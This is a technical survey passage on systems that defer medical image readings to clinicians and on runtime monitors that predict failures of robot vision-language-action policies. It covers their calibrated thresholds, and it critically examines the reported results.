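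$$A(z)=\begin{cases}\lambda\, d_+(z)-(1-\lambda)\,h_+(z) & z<\theta\\ (1-\lambda)\,h_-(z)-\lambda\, d_-(z) & z\ge\theta\end{cases}$$

The curve $d_+$ shows how common each score is among diseased patients whom clinicians flagged, and $d_-$ shows the same for those they cleared, both as a share of all diseased patients. The curves $h_+$ and $h_-$ do the same for healthy patients. CoDoC defers to the clinician wherever $A(z)$ is positive.

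Suppose the past cases include 200 cancers and 10,000 healthy women. In a range of scores just below $\theta$, clinicians flagged 6 of the cancers and 100 of the healthy women. Deferring the cases in this range to clinicians raises sensitivity by 3 percentage points and lowers specificity by 1. This is worthwhile if sensitivity and specificity have equal weight, but with $\lambda = 0.2$ the weighted gain is 0.6 and the weighted loss is 0.8, so CoDoC accepts the network's result.

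### Why the deferred scores form a band

A disease score near 0 means that the network is confident the disease is absent, and a score near 1 means it is confident the disease is present. Doubtful cases lie in between, so the gate needs a lower and an upper cut-off. A single threshold on stated confidence also produces a band, but always one centred on 0.5. The best band may lie elsewhere, because the clinicians' accuracy varies with the score too:

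| Disease score | Network right | Clinicians right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 99% | 97% | Accept |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 90% | 94% | Defer |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 65% | 80% | Defer |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 75% | 70% | Accept |
| 0.8 to 1 | 95% | 90% | Accept |

In this made-up example, the network is less reliable between 0.5 and 0.8 than between 0.1 and 0.3. A gate based only on the network's reliability would defer cases in the fourth row before those in the second, but clinicians would make more errors than the network on the fourth-row cases.

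An earlier method tries many pairs of cut-offs and keeps the pair that works best on past cases. When those cases include few cancers, many pairs work equally well. For example, if two neighbouring cancers have scores of 0.31 and 0.47, moving a cut-off within that range doesn't change how many cancers the gate defers. CoDoC uses kernel density estimation, which replaces each case with a small bump and adds the bumps into a smooth curve, so the advantage crosses zero at definite scores. The two methods gave nearly identical results on large datasets, but CoDoC did better on a US dataset with only 26 cancers available for fitting the curves.

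### Breast screening

The UK test set contained mammograms taken between 2012 and 2015 from 25,856 women at two screening centres in England. Biopsies confirmed cancer in 414 of them within 39 months. In UK practice, two readers interpret each mammogram, and a third may settle the result. Dvijotham and colleagues compared this double reading with the first reader alone, the network alone and CoDoC:

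| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, deferring to first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

Of every 1,000 women, about 16 had cancer. Double reading recalled 48 women for further assessment, about 11 of whom had cancer. CoDoC with deferral to double reading recalled 41, again including about 11 with cancer, and needed a third as many readings. These specificities imply that false positives fell by about a fifth, though the abstract gives 25%.

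Dvijotham and Cemgil write that CoDoC achieved its reduction "without missing any true positives". This can only mean that it found as many cancers as double reading did. Both missed nearly a third of the 414 cancers, though some of those missed were presumably not yet visible. Even with equal totals, CoDoC may have found some cancers that the readers missed and missed some that they found.

Dvijotham and colleagues also make a less convincing claim, that CoDoC with deferral to a single reader was more accurate than double reading while using 15% of one reader's workload. At that setting, it raised about 100 fewer false alarms across the test set but found about 13 fewer cancers. Whether that is an improvement depends on how one weighs a missed cancer against an unnecessary recall. In their statistical tests, they treated a sensitivity up to 5 points lower as acceptable.

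On the US dataset with few cancers, CoDoC used a network from different developers. The network alone had a sensitivity of 86.7% and a specificity of 70.0%, much worse than the radiologists' 96.7% and 84.5%. CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity, raised specificity to 90.9% and halved the number of readings. A weak network can evidently still help if it is reliable over part of its score range. But the test set had only about 30 cancers, so these sensitivities correspond to 26 cancers found by the network alone and 29 by the radiologists or CoDoC.

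### Tuberculosis screening

Hospitals also use chest X-rays to decide who should have a laboratory test for tuberculosis. Dvijotham and colleagues used X-rays from 23,954 people who attended three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, between 2014 and 2016. Three radiologists and five commercial AI products had read the X-rays. The researchers fitted CoDoC on half of the cases and tested it on the other half, using the laboratory test result as the true outcome.

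The radiologists had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 62.4%. All five products did at least slightly better on both measures:

| Product | Sensitivity alone | Specificity alone | Sensitivity with CoDoC | Specificity with CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 65.6% | 90.5% | 68.3% |
| 2 | 89.5% | 62.5% | 89.3% | 64.2% |
| 3 | 89.7% | 62.7% | 89.2% | 67.7% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 67.9% | 90.6% | 70.8% |
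| 5 | 92.8% | 69.1% | 91.8% | 71.7% |

CoDoC reduced false positives by about 8%, 5% and 13% for the first three products, with slightly lower sensitivity. A radiologist had to read between a quarter and a third of the X-rays. So readers who are less accurate overall can still be useful on selected cases.

For products 4 and 5, the specificity gained was not worth the sensitivity lost. To find out whether a better deferral rule could have helped, Dvijotham and colleagues allowed up to ten separate bands and fitted them directly to the test cases. This is not a fair test of a rule, but it gives an upper limit for any rule based on the score alone. Even this limit was barely above the performance of the products alone. A hospital could run the same calculation on its own records before paying for a deferral system.

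All of the CoDoC results are retrospective. The researchers simulated each workflow from stored scores, clinicians' earlier opinions and known outcomes. They also assumed that clinicians read each image without seeing the network's result, but radiologists who know that a case was referred to them because the network was unsure may read it differently.

### Training the network around the clinician

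CoDoC leaves the primary network as it is. Mozannar and Sontag instead train the network and the deferral decision together, by adding a "defer" output to the ordinary labels. If $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label and $p_\bot$ the probability it gives to "defer", the penalty for one training example is

$$-\log p_y - \mathbf{1}\{\text{expert right}\}\,\log p_\bot$$

A higher probability for the correct label always reduces the penalty, while a higher probability for deferring reduces it only when the expert is right. Engineers can also give the first term less weight on examples the expert gets right, so that the network specializes in the examples the expert gets wrong. This resembles SelectiveNet's idea of not training on examples the network will skip, except that here the expert's ability determines which examples to skip.

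Mozannar and Sontag compared this joint method with training one model for the labels and another for the expert's accuracy, then following whichever was more confident. One test used small photographs and a simulated expert who always recognized five of the ten classes and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, the joint method was 70.1% accurate and the separate models were 62.3% accurate. In another test, answers sampled from real human annotators were 95.2% accurate on their own. The joint method reached 96.3%, and the separate models reached 95.1%.

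They also ran tests on chest X-rays, but with simulated experts. One expert was always right if the X-ray showed a support device, which might indicate a known medical history, and was right 70% of the time otherwise. For five findings, the joint method's best ROC-AUC was 1.6 to 4.3 points above that of the separate models. Real radiologists' errors are unlikely to follow such a simple pattern, so the gain in a hospital could be smaller.

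Deferral systems that account for the expert's strengths still need to measure the network's uncertainty. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added an uncertainty estimate to learned deferral. For pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, their method deferred 36% of patients instead of 69%. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct, was 0.96 for both.

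### Clinicians who see only the hard cases

A deferral system changes which images clinicians read. Their average accuracy on an ordinary list of images is a poor estimate of $1-q$, because the network has already handled the easy images. CoDoC partly avoids this problem by estimating the clinicians' accuracy at each score the network gives.

*Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* tested deferral on X-rays from patients who might have acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure. Physicians alone were 80.8% accurate and the network alone 84.7%. When the network read first and deferred to physicians if unsure, accuracy was 86.9%, and the network could decide up to 79% of cases. If it did decide 79%, the 2.2-point gain over the network alone came entirely from the other 21%, where physicians must have been about ten points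 more accurate than the network. But the confidence intervals overlap, so the gain is uncertain. When physicians read first and passed the cases they were unsure of to the network, accuracy was 82.4%.

Clinicians may not do as well on every set of hard images. Gueta (2026) reports in the Hebrew article *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* that researchers from the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital in Israel found that professionals' accuracy fell to about 37% on difficult X-rays, while their confidence stayed very high. If a network were right on half of such images, deferring them to clinicians would lower accuracy, and the drop would not show in the clinicians' confidence.

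Individual clinicians also differ. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC with UK readers whose opinions they had not used to fit it. Every reader improved in sensitivity, specificity or both, with average gains of 5.4 points in sensitivity and 0.9 in specificity. But this test also used recorded readings of complete screening lists, so it cannot show how a reader would perform after months of seeing only doubtful mammograms.

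### Abstention studies in 2025 and 2026

Most recent work on medical images measures only the network's uncertainty. Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, used a network that gives separate probabilities for four findings, including an enlarged heart and pleural effusion. Their failure score is the binary entropy of each probability $p$:

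$$H(p) = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

Entropy peaks at about 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5 and falls to zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. A threshold of 0.58 therefore withholds images with $p$ between about 0.27 and 0.73. This gate needs no second network and does not factor in how well radiologists read the withheld images.

The 2025 results were mixed. On X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the ROC-AUC among accepted cases fell for three of the four findings. For pleural effusion, it dropped from 80.9% to 78.6%, even though the gate withheld 46% of cases. A likely reason, described by Mozannar and Sontag, is that a network is confident about most of its negative results when a disease is rare. A gate therefore accepts nearly all of these results, including those for diseased patients whom the network confidently missed. These patients then make up a larger share of the accepted cases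 with the disease, which lowers the ROC-AUC.

Yesil (2026) reported in November, in *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors*, that a revised version had appeared in *Scientific Reports*. In this version, the system abstains on each finding separately, and the results are given as balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. At 70% coverage on the NIH images, balanced accuracy rose by 0.07 to 0.09, reducing balanced error by 25% to 36%. ApartsinProjects' *Selective Multipathology Chest X-Ray Classification via Rejection Mechanisms (R3)* (2026), the project page for a June manuscript, gives a wider range of 0.04 to 0.09 and a test set of 11,212 images.

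These gains apply only to the findings the network kept. The published figures don't include radiologists' accuracy on the other 30%, so the accuracy of the whole system is unknown. Radiologists may also have to open more than 30% of the images, because an image needs review if even one of its four findings is withheld. If the gate withheld each finding on 30% of images, independently of the others, it would accept all four on only 24% of images. Withheld findings probably occur together, which would raise that share, but it could not exceed 70%.

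*DEGRE* (Hong, Bach and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural monitor, a small gating network that learns to separate correct predictions from incorrect ones using the average confidence of an ensemble and the disagreement among its members. On 12 sets of medical images, it reduced selective risk, averaged over all levels of coverage, by 68.2% compared with a standard ensemble. This gain is far larger than monitors achieved in the broad benchmarks of selective prediction, but it too was measured without a clinician.

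Abstention can also filter a general-purpose model's answers to questions about medical images. *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* (2026) excluded questions when the model's repeated answers differed too much in meaning. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% on all the radiology questions to 76.3% on those that remained, so almost a quarter of the accepted answers were still wrong.

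Another option is to show the radiologist the uncertainty instead of using it to withhold a reading. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a mammogram system designed this way to counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's result too readily. The system's reported sensitivity was 93%, and its negative predictive value, the share of negative results that were correct, was 94.6%. So 5.4% of women with a negative result had cancer, compared with only 1.6% of all women in the UK screening data. The test group therefore probably contained a much higher proportion of women with cancer than an ordinary screening population.

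### Scores that drift between hospitals

A deferral band is the range of scores for which the system sends an image to a clinician, and it works only while a given score keeps the same meaning. Suppose a hospital defers images that score from 0.2 to 0.6, and a new scanner lowers every score by 0.15. A doubtful image that would have scored 0.3 now scores 0.15, and the system clears the patient without a clinician reading the image.

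Aperstein and colleagues found that, for an enlarged heart, the same entropy threshold of 0.58 withheld 15.5% of cases in a Spanish collection of X-rays and 25.2% in the NIH collection. A hospital that planned its staffing around the first rate but encountered the second would have over 60% more withheld cases to read than it expected.

CoDoC worked at a US screening centre that had supplied no training data for the primary network, after Dvijotham and colleagues refitted the curves to 4,392 local cases and used another 4,391 to choose the settings. The primary network performed worse there than in the UK, but CoDoC still raised specificity from the radiologists' 88.0% to 91.2% at the same sensitivity and roughly halved the number of readings. This result supports local refitting, but does not show that a band from one hospital can be used at another.

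Refitting takes time because it requires true outcomes. The UK researchers followed women for 39 months, so a centre that changed its scanner today would have to wait more than three years for equally complete data. Meanwhile, staff can track the share of cases the system defers, which they can measure without knowing the outcomes. A sudden change in that share would suggest that the scores have shifted, but the scores could also shift without changing it.

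Using the system also removes some of the data needed to refit it. Clinicians no longer read the images that the network decides alone, so there are no new opinions to compare with its results at those scores. This will matter more as networks issue reports themselves. A September 2026 certification allows software from the company Vara to report normal breast screens in 32 European countries without a radiologist's review (Blake, 2026, *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*). A hospital can still collect these opinions by having radiologists read a random sample of the accepted images, without telling them which ones the network has cleared.

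## Robot arms: stopping a policy that is about to fail

A medical monitor can judge each image separately, because each reading is right or wrong. A robot arm makes hundreds of small movements to put a pot on a stove, and few of them are right or wrong in themselves, so its monitor has to predict during the attempt whether the whole task will succeed.

The primary network here is a policy, a network that turns what the robot senses into movements. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA takes in camera images, the position of the arm and an instruction such as "place the green block on the yellow block". It outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of planned movements. The robot carries out the first few movements, and the VLA then plans again from new images. One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout.

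One VLA can attempt many tasks, including some that were not in its training data. According to *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025), success rates are typically 80% to 90% on familiar tasks but only 30% to 60% on new ones. Collecting failures and training a separate monitor for every new task would be impractical, so Gu, Ju and colleagues trained one monitor, also called SAFE, on several tasks and tested it on others.

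### Reading the policy's last layer

SAFE reads the values in the VLA's last layer, just before it converts them into movements. Gu and colleagues chose these values after plotting them in two dimensions for a VLA called $\pi_0$-FAST. In failed rollouts of different tasks, the values gathered in the same region, which they call the "failure zone". In one rollout, the values entered this region when the robot dropped a pot. But failures of another VLA, OpenVLA, formed many small clusters, and the plot for a real robot showed no clear separation.

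The monitor has only one or two layers, and Gu and colleagues built it in two variants. The simpler one is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary small network $g$ that processes the features $e_\tau$ of each step separately. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns each result into a number between 0 and 1, and the failure score is the running total:

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma(g(e_\tau))$$

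At step $t$ the score is therefore between 0 and $t$. Let $y_i$ be 1 if rollout $i$ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Training reduces

$$L_{\text{MLP}} = \sum_i \Big[\,y_i \sum_t (t - s_{i,t}) + (1-y_i)\sum_t s_{i,t}\Big]$$

The score at each step is the running total of the network's outputs. The loss adds up the scores if the rollout succeeded, or how far each score falls short of its maximum if it failed. For example, if the network outputs 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9 at three steps, the scores are 0.2, 0.9 and 1.8, out of maximums of 1, 2 and 3. The loss is 0.2 + 0.9 + 1.8 = 2.9 if the rollout succeeded and 0.8 + 1.1 + 1.2 = 3.1 if it failed. The first output counts in all three scores and the last in only one, so this loss puts the most weight on the earliest steps.

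The other variant is an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a summary of earlier steps forward. Its score stays between 0 and 1, and its loss is the usual logarithmic penalty for classifiers:

$$L_{\text{LSTM}} = -\sum_i \sum_t \big[\,y_i \log s_{i,t} + (1-y_i)\log(1-s_{i,t})\big]$$

The formula in the paper lacks the minus sign, without which training would reward wrong scores.

Both variants learn only from the outcome of each rollout, so nobody has to mark when a failure began. But every step of a failed rollout then counts as a failure, including those before anything went wrong.

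SAFE adds less than a millisecond to each step. The main alternative is to have the VLA produce several action chunks and measure how much they differ. Producing ten chunks instead of one makes $\pi_0$, a related VLA, 1.5 times slower and $\pi_0$-FAST 2.2 times slower.

### Results on unseen tasks

Gu and colleagues tested three VLAs on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated tasks, with 50 rollouts per task and three tasks held out. They also tested a version of $\pi_0$ in another simulator, SimplerEnv, with two robots and one held-out task for each.

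The LIBERO simulator stops a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds but lets a failing robot continue to the time limit, so a monitor could separate successes from failures perfectly just by counting steps. The MLP variant could easily exploit this, because its score can never fall. To remove this misleading clue, the researchers compared all rollouts of a task at the length of the shortest one.

The table gives ROC-AUC on unseen tasks. The distance score compares the current features with stored features from successful and failed rollouts, and is the best of the alternatives on average. OpenVLA and $\pi_0$-FAST output movements as tokens, each with a probability, and the last row uses the least likely token (labeled "max prob." in the paper).

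| Failure score | OpenVLA, LIBERO | $\pi_0$-FAST, LIBERO | $\pi_0$, LIBERO | $\pi_0$, SimplerEnv | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, MLP | 73.5% | 80.4% | 73.3% | 84.8% | 78.0% |
| SAFE, LSTM | 72.5% | 84.5% | 71.1% | 80.1% | 77.0% |
| Distance to stored features | 69.5% | 84.6% | 70.3% | 71.3% | 73.9% |
| Token probability | 53.8% | 69.4% | – | – | 61.6% |

The 61.6% for token probability covers only two of the four settings, because $\pi_0$ does not output tokens. The MLP variant averages 77.0% in those two settings, so its advantage remains large.

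The four-point lead over the distance score is less well supported. Most of it comes from SimplerEnv, where each robot had a single unseen task. With $\pi_0$-FAST, the distance score did better than the MLP. The features evidently contain useful information about failure, but extracting it may not always require a trained monitor.

The real-robot results were much weaker. Gu and colleagues recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks with a Franka arm, and held out three tasks at a time. SAFE's MLP variant had a ROC-AUC of 86.8% on the training tasks but only 64.2% on the unseen ones. On the unseen tasks, the best distance score reached 60.3% and token probability scored 48.6%, which is chance level. SAFE's result varied by about six points depending on which tasks were held out, so its lead could be luck. Gu and colleagues suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so the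 failures had less in common.

### A threshold for the whole rollout

The gate compares the score with a threshold at every step, and each comparison is another opportunity for a false alarm. If the chance of a false alarm is 1% per step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one in 100 steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Keeping the total chance of a false alarm during a successful rollout to 5% would require a chance of about 0.05% per step. Neighbouring steps look alike, so the true total is probably lower, but the dependence between steps is hard to estimate. The error-rate guarantees for single predictions don't help here because they assume independent examples. A better approach is to treat each rollout as one example and limit the share of successful rollouts that ever raise an alarm.

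Gu and colleagues set the stopping threshold with conformal prediction, which uses the ranking of past scores. Their threshold changes over time. The MLP variant adds to its score at each step, so a successful rollout that adds 0.1 per step reaches 10 after 100 steps. A constant threshold of 10 would not stop a rollout that adds 0.6 per step until step 17, although the two rollouts' scores differ from the start.

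To build the threshold, engineers divide a set of successful rollouts into two parts. From one part they calculate the average score $\mu_t$ at each step and the typical spread $w_t$ around it. For each of the $n$ rollouts in the other part, they find the largest excess over the average, measured in units of the spread:

$$m_i = \max_t \frac{s_{i,t} - \mu_t}{w_t}$$

This reduces an entire rollout to one number. If $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable rate of false alarms, engineers sort the $n$ numbers and take the $k$-th smallest, $q$, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up. The threshold at step $t$ is

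$$\delta_t = \mu_t + q\,w_t$$

Only the upper limit matters, because an unusually low failure score is no cause for alarm. If the average is 0.20, the spread is 0.05 and $q$ is 2.4, the threshold is $0.20 + 2.4 \times 0.05 = 0.32$. Later in the rollout, when the average is 0.30 and the spread is 0.10, the threshold is 0.54.

A new successful rollout crosses the threshold at some step only if its largest excess is above $q$. If the new rollout resembles the earlier ones, its excess is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking. The chance that it ranks above the $k$-th place is $(n+1-k)/(n+1)$, which is at most $\alpha$. With 19 rollouts and a limit of 10%, $k$ is 18, so the new rollout raises a false alarm only if it ranks 19th or 20th out of 20, a 10% chance. A limit of 1% needs at least 99 successful rollouts, because with fewer, $k$ would be larger than $n$.

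The guarantee covers only false alarms. The calculation uses no failed rollouts, and a threshold so high that the alarm never sounds would also satisfy the guarantee. Gu and colleagues write that an alarm indicates failure with "nominal confidence" $1-\alpha$, but the share of alarms that are real also depends on how many failures the monitor catches and how common failures are.

The guarantee also assumes that the rollouts in use resemble those used to set the threshold. SAFE deliberately breaks this assumption by applying a threshold set on familiar tasks to new ones. In the tests, false alarms exceeded the chosen limit on three of the five benchmarks. The other scores had the same problem.

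### Labelling the steps before a failure

An alarm is most useful before the gripper knocks over a mug. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that SAFE's labels are poorly suited to early warning. A monitor trained on images of a mug that has already fallen learns to recognize failures that have already happened. From each failed rollout, their monitor, VLA-TuG, trains only on the steps up to the failure, all labelled as failures. Labelling the later steps as normal would be worse than leaving them out, because they show scenes in which the robot has failed.

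This method requires the time of each failure. Podolinsky and colleagues used Google's Gemini model to mark the earliest point in each video where the mistake was apparent or a person would have taken over. The labelling cost about one cent per failed rollout. VLA-TuG is an LSTM that takes features from inside the VLA as input. An additional output predicts which of ten types of failure is coming, such as a bad grasp or the wrong object.

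A failure counts as detected early only if the alarm comes at or before the marked time. The table shows the average share of failures detected early as the false-alarm rate rises from 0% to 40%. Flagging rollouts at random at the first step would score 20%. The simulated tasks come from LIBERO-X, a larger benchmark. The last column shows VLA-TuG retrained with SAFE's labels.

| Unseen tasks | VLA-TuG | SAFE, LSTM | SAFE, MLP | VLA-TuG with SAFE's labels |
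|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 40.2% | 40.4% | 42.3% | 38.4% |
| New combinations of familiar elements | 47.0% | 41.2% | 46.2% | 31.3% |
| New skills | 39.0% | 30.1% | 23.5% | 21.6% |
| Real robot | 25.8% | 25.1% | 20.2% | – |

The new labels help most when the robot needs a skill the monitor wasn't trained on, such as pressing a button. The last column is the best evidence for them, because only the labels differ. On the real robot, VLA-TuG was not much better than random flagging. It had a small lead there, but when the researchers moved the failure times one second later, SAFE's LSTM variant did better.

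Early detection is an imperfect measure, because an alarm at the first step counts as early whatever caused it. When Gu and colleagues compared SAFE's alarms with failure times marked by a person, SAFE had flagged 40% of $\pi_0$-FAST's failures on LIBERO after one step. The robot had barely moved, so the monitor was probably responding to a difficult starting scene or task. This is different from detecting that a grasp is going wrong, but it could still be useful, because the system could ask a person before starting.

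Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, also criticize SAFE's labels but correct them in the opposite way. They label the steps before a failure as normal and the later ones as failing, because a robot that is still reaching correctly for a cup has not failed yet. To reduce the labeling, they first train the monitor on signs in the robot's movements, such as abrupt changes of plan or an arm that hardly moves. People then label only the rollouts the monitor is least certain about, up to 15% of the total.

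On unseen tasks with $\pi_0$, FailureSpot's MLP variant identified failing steps with a ROC-AUC of 90.5%, compared with 76.6% for SAFE's. For whole rollouts, the figures were 81.8% and 67.7%. With OpenVLA, FailureSpot was no better than SAFE, possibly because OpenVLA plans one movement at a time, so it has no overlapping plans to compare. All these tests were simulations.

The MLP variant needed the human labels, because without them it ranked unseen $\pi_0$ rollouts with a ROC-AUC of 30.4%, well below chance. Ma and colleagues observed that $\pi_0$ often repeats the same failed grasp, which produces consistent plans that achieve nothing.

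A monitor trained on FailureSpot's labels learns to recognize that the robot is failing now, while one trained on VLA-TuG's learns to predict that it will fail. FailureSpot's labels are enough for stopping a stuck robot, but preventing a collision requires earlier warning. Podolinsky and colleagues reimplemented FailureSpot from its paper's description, and their version's early-detection scores on unseen LIBERO-X tasks were only 20% to 26%.

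### Limiting false alarms and missed failures together

The conformal threshold doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses, though missed failures may be more dangerous than false alarms. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore require that at most a share $\alpha$ of successful rollouts raise an alarm and that at least a share $\beta$ of failed rollouts raise one in time. To find a threshold that meets both requirements, they use the Learn-then-Test method, which needs failed rollouts as well as successful ones.

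Learn-then-Test assumes that a candidate threshold violates at least one limit, and accepts the threshold only if the recorded rollouts would be very unlikely under that assumption. Suppose there are 80 successful and 100 failed rollouts, $\alpha$ is 20% and $\beta$ is 35%. If the true false-alarm rate were 20%, the expected number of false alarms among the 80 successes would be 16, and the chance of six or fewer would be about 0.18%. If the true early-detection rate were 35%, the chance of catching at least 50 of the 100 failures in time would be about 0.15%. A threshold with six false alarms and 50 early detections passes if the larger probability, 0.18%, is low enough.

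Podolinsky and colleagues required it to be at most 0.25%. From each of 40 starting points in a list of 181 thresholds, they tested thresholds in order until one failed. Across all 40 starting points, this allows at most a 10% chance that any accepted threshold violates a limit. They then chose the accepted threshold that detected the most failures early. If none passes, the method returns no threshold, and engineers learn before deployment that the monitor cannot meet the requirements.

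In the example, certifying a false-alarm limit of 20% requires an observed rate of no more than 7.5%, because seven false alarms would be too many. On the real robot, each run had only 12 to 14 successful rollouts for setting the threshold, too few to certify both limits, so the researchers tested the method only in simulation.

They ran it 14 times on LIBERO-X with different training data or held-out tasks. With a false-alarm limit of 10%, it certified none of the runs. With looser limits, it certified between seven and ten, and on familiar tasks both limits held in every certified run. On unseen tasks, the two limits held at different rates:

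| False-alarm limit | Required early detection | Runs certified | False-alarm limit held | Early-detection limit held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 71% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 57% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 57% |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 60% | 80% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 90% |

At most 57% of the certified runs in the second row can have met both limits, so the limits are more like targets than guarantees when the policy shifts to new tasks.

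For comparison, Podolinsky and colleagues applied two conformal methods to the same monitor: SAFE's time-varying threshold and a constant threshold based on each successful rollout's highest score. Neither method limits missed failures, so only false alarms can be compared. On familiar tasks, the conformal methods kept within the false-alarm limit in 50% to 79% of runs. Individual runs can exceed the limit because the conformal guarantee applies only to the average over many sets of calibration rollouts. At a limit of 20%, the constant threshold averaged 19.2% false alarms. Learn-then-Test gives a stronger guarantee, that the limit will hold for at least 90% of calibration sets.

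On unseen tasks, the two conformal methods met the false-alarm limits in the table in 0% to 29% of runs. The abstract gives a maximum of 21%, which is correct only for the constant threshold. Both methods did better at the 10% limit, which the constant threshold met in 50% of runs and the time-varying threshold in 36%, but Learn-then-Test certified nothing at that limit.

The comparison is biased towards Learn-then-Test, because its percentages leave out the runs it did not certify, while the conformal percentages include all 14. It also raises fewer false alarms partly by catching fewer failures. At the 20% limit on unseen tasks, it flagged 15.5% of successful rollouts and caught 37.0% of failures in time, compared with 37.2% and 61.8% for the constant conformal threshold. The 14 runs also used only ten different sets of unseen tasks.

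If engineers know how often the policy fails, they can use both limits to calculate a minimum share of alarms that are real. This minimum was between 58% and 71% for the limits in the table, but more than half of the LIBERO-X rollouts failed. For a policy that fails in one attempt out of ten, limits of 20% and 35% guarantee only that at least 16% of alarms are real.

### Requiring both alarms or accepting either

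Some monitors use two warning signs and need a rule for combining them. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes one such monitor, FIPER, which learns only from successful rollouts. One of its scores measures how unfamiliar the camera images are. A fixed network with random weights turns each image's features into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce that list for images from successful rollouts. The second network reproduces the list poorly when an image is unfamiliar.

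The other score measures uncertainty in the planned movements. The policy produces many plans for the same image, and the score is their entropy, which is high when the plans are scattered. Variance would be misleading because it is also high when half of the plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, even if every plan is good. Entropy stays fairly low in that case because the plans form two tight groups. FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps.

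FIPER stops the robot only if both scores are above their thresholds at the same time. If each score alone raises a false alarm in at most 5% of successful rollouts, requiring both keeps the combined rate to at most 5%, while accepting either allows up to 10%. However, requiring both also misses every failure that either score misses.

Römer and colleagues tested both rules on five tasks, including stacking blocks, folding a rope and pushing a chair. The table gives averages over false-alarm limits from 1% to 10%. The last column shows when the alarm came, as a share of the maximum rollout length.

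| Rule | Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Either | Constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Both | Time-varying | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either | Time-varying | 100% | 95% | 2% |

FIPER's main results use the threshold in the third row, which had the best combination of accuracy and early warning. The proven limit on false alarms does not apply to this threshold, because Römer and colleagues set it separately at each step. The chance of a false alarm therefore grows over the rollout, as in the calculation that gave 63%. Even the constant threshold gave more false alarms than its limits allowed, presumably because many test rollouts used objects or starting positions altered from those in the calibration rollouts.

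Whether to accept either alarm or require both depends on how bad a missed failure is compared with a false alarm. Suppose a policy fails in 100 of 1,000 rollouts. With the constant threshold, accepting either alarm catches 34 more failures than requiring both, but raises 396 more false alarms. Accepting either is worthwhile only if a missed failure is at least 12 times as bad as a false alarm. That is plausible for an arm working beside a person, but less so for one sorting plastic blocks behind a fence. Römer and colleagues also recommend accepting either alarm when failures could injure people or damage expensive equipment.

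*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses two scores and accepts an alarm from either one. The first measures how far the VLA's last-layer features are from those of its training data. The second compares the unused part of the previous plan with the new plan for the same moments, and it rises when the robot's planned path keeps changing. Neither score needs failed rollouts, and because neither needs additional plans, the monitor is fast enough to run during control.

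They tested two VLAs on six real-robot tasks, with about 80 rollouts each. Which score worked better depended on the task. With a VLA called X-VLA, the plan comparison had an area under the precision-recall curve of 92% on a task with blocks and 83% on one with a drawer, while the feature distance had 83% and 90%. Together they reached 86% and 91%. A rule that requires both alarms would have missed failures that only one score detected. FIPER's rule works better when most failures involve both unfamiliar images and scattered plans, as they did in Römer and colleagues' experiments.

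VLA-FAIL uses constant conformal thresholds because its rollouts vary greatly in length. Step 200 might be near the end of one rollout and in the middle of another, so the average score at that step would mix different stages of the task.

### Monitoring without access to the policy

SAFE and VLA-TuG need the VLA's internal values, which a supplier may not reveal. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses only the camera images and the planned movements. These go into a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, here as image features. The monitor takes the sequence of predictions as input and learns from the final outcomes of rollouts. It has to judge each scene using earlier steps, because a cup on a table is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after the robot has tried to lift it.

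This helped most on simulated household tasks that lasted 8,557 steps on average. Foresight's balanced accuracy was 78%, compared with 64% for the best alternative, SAFE's LSTM variant. Zhang and colleagues chose the false-alarm limit that gave each method its highest balanced accuracy, so these figures are probably optimistic. Foresight's lead in ROC-AUC was smaller, at 76% against 72%.

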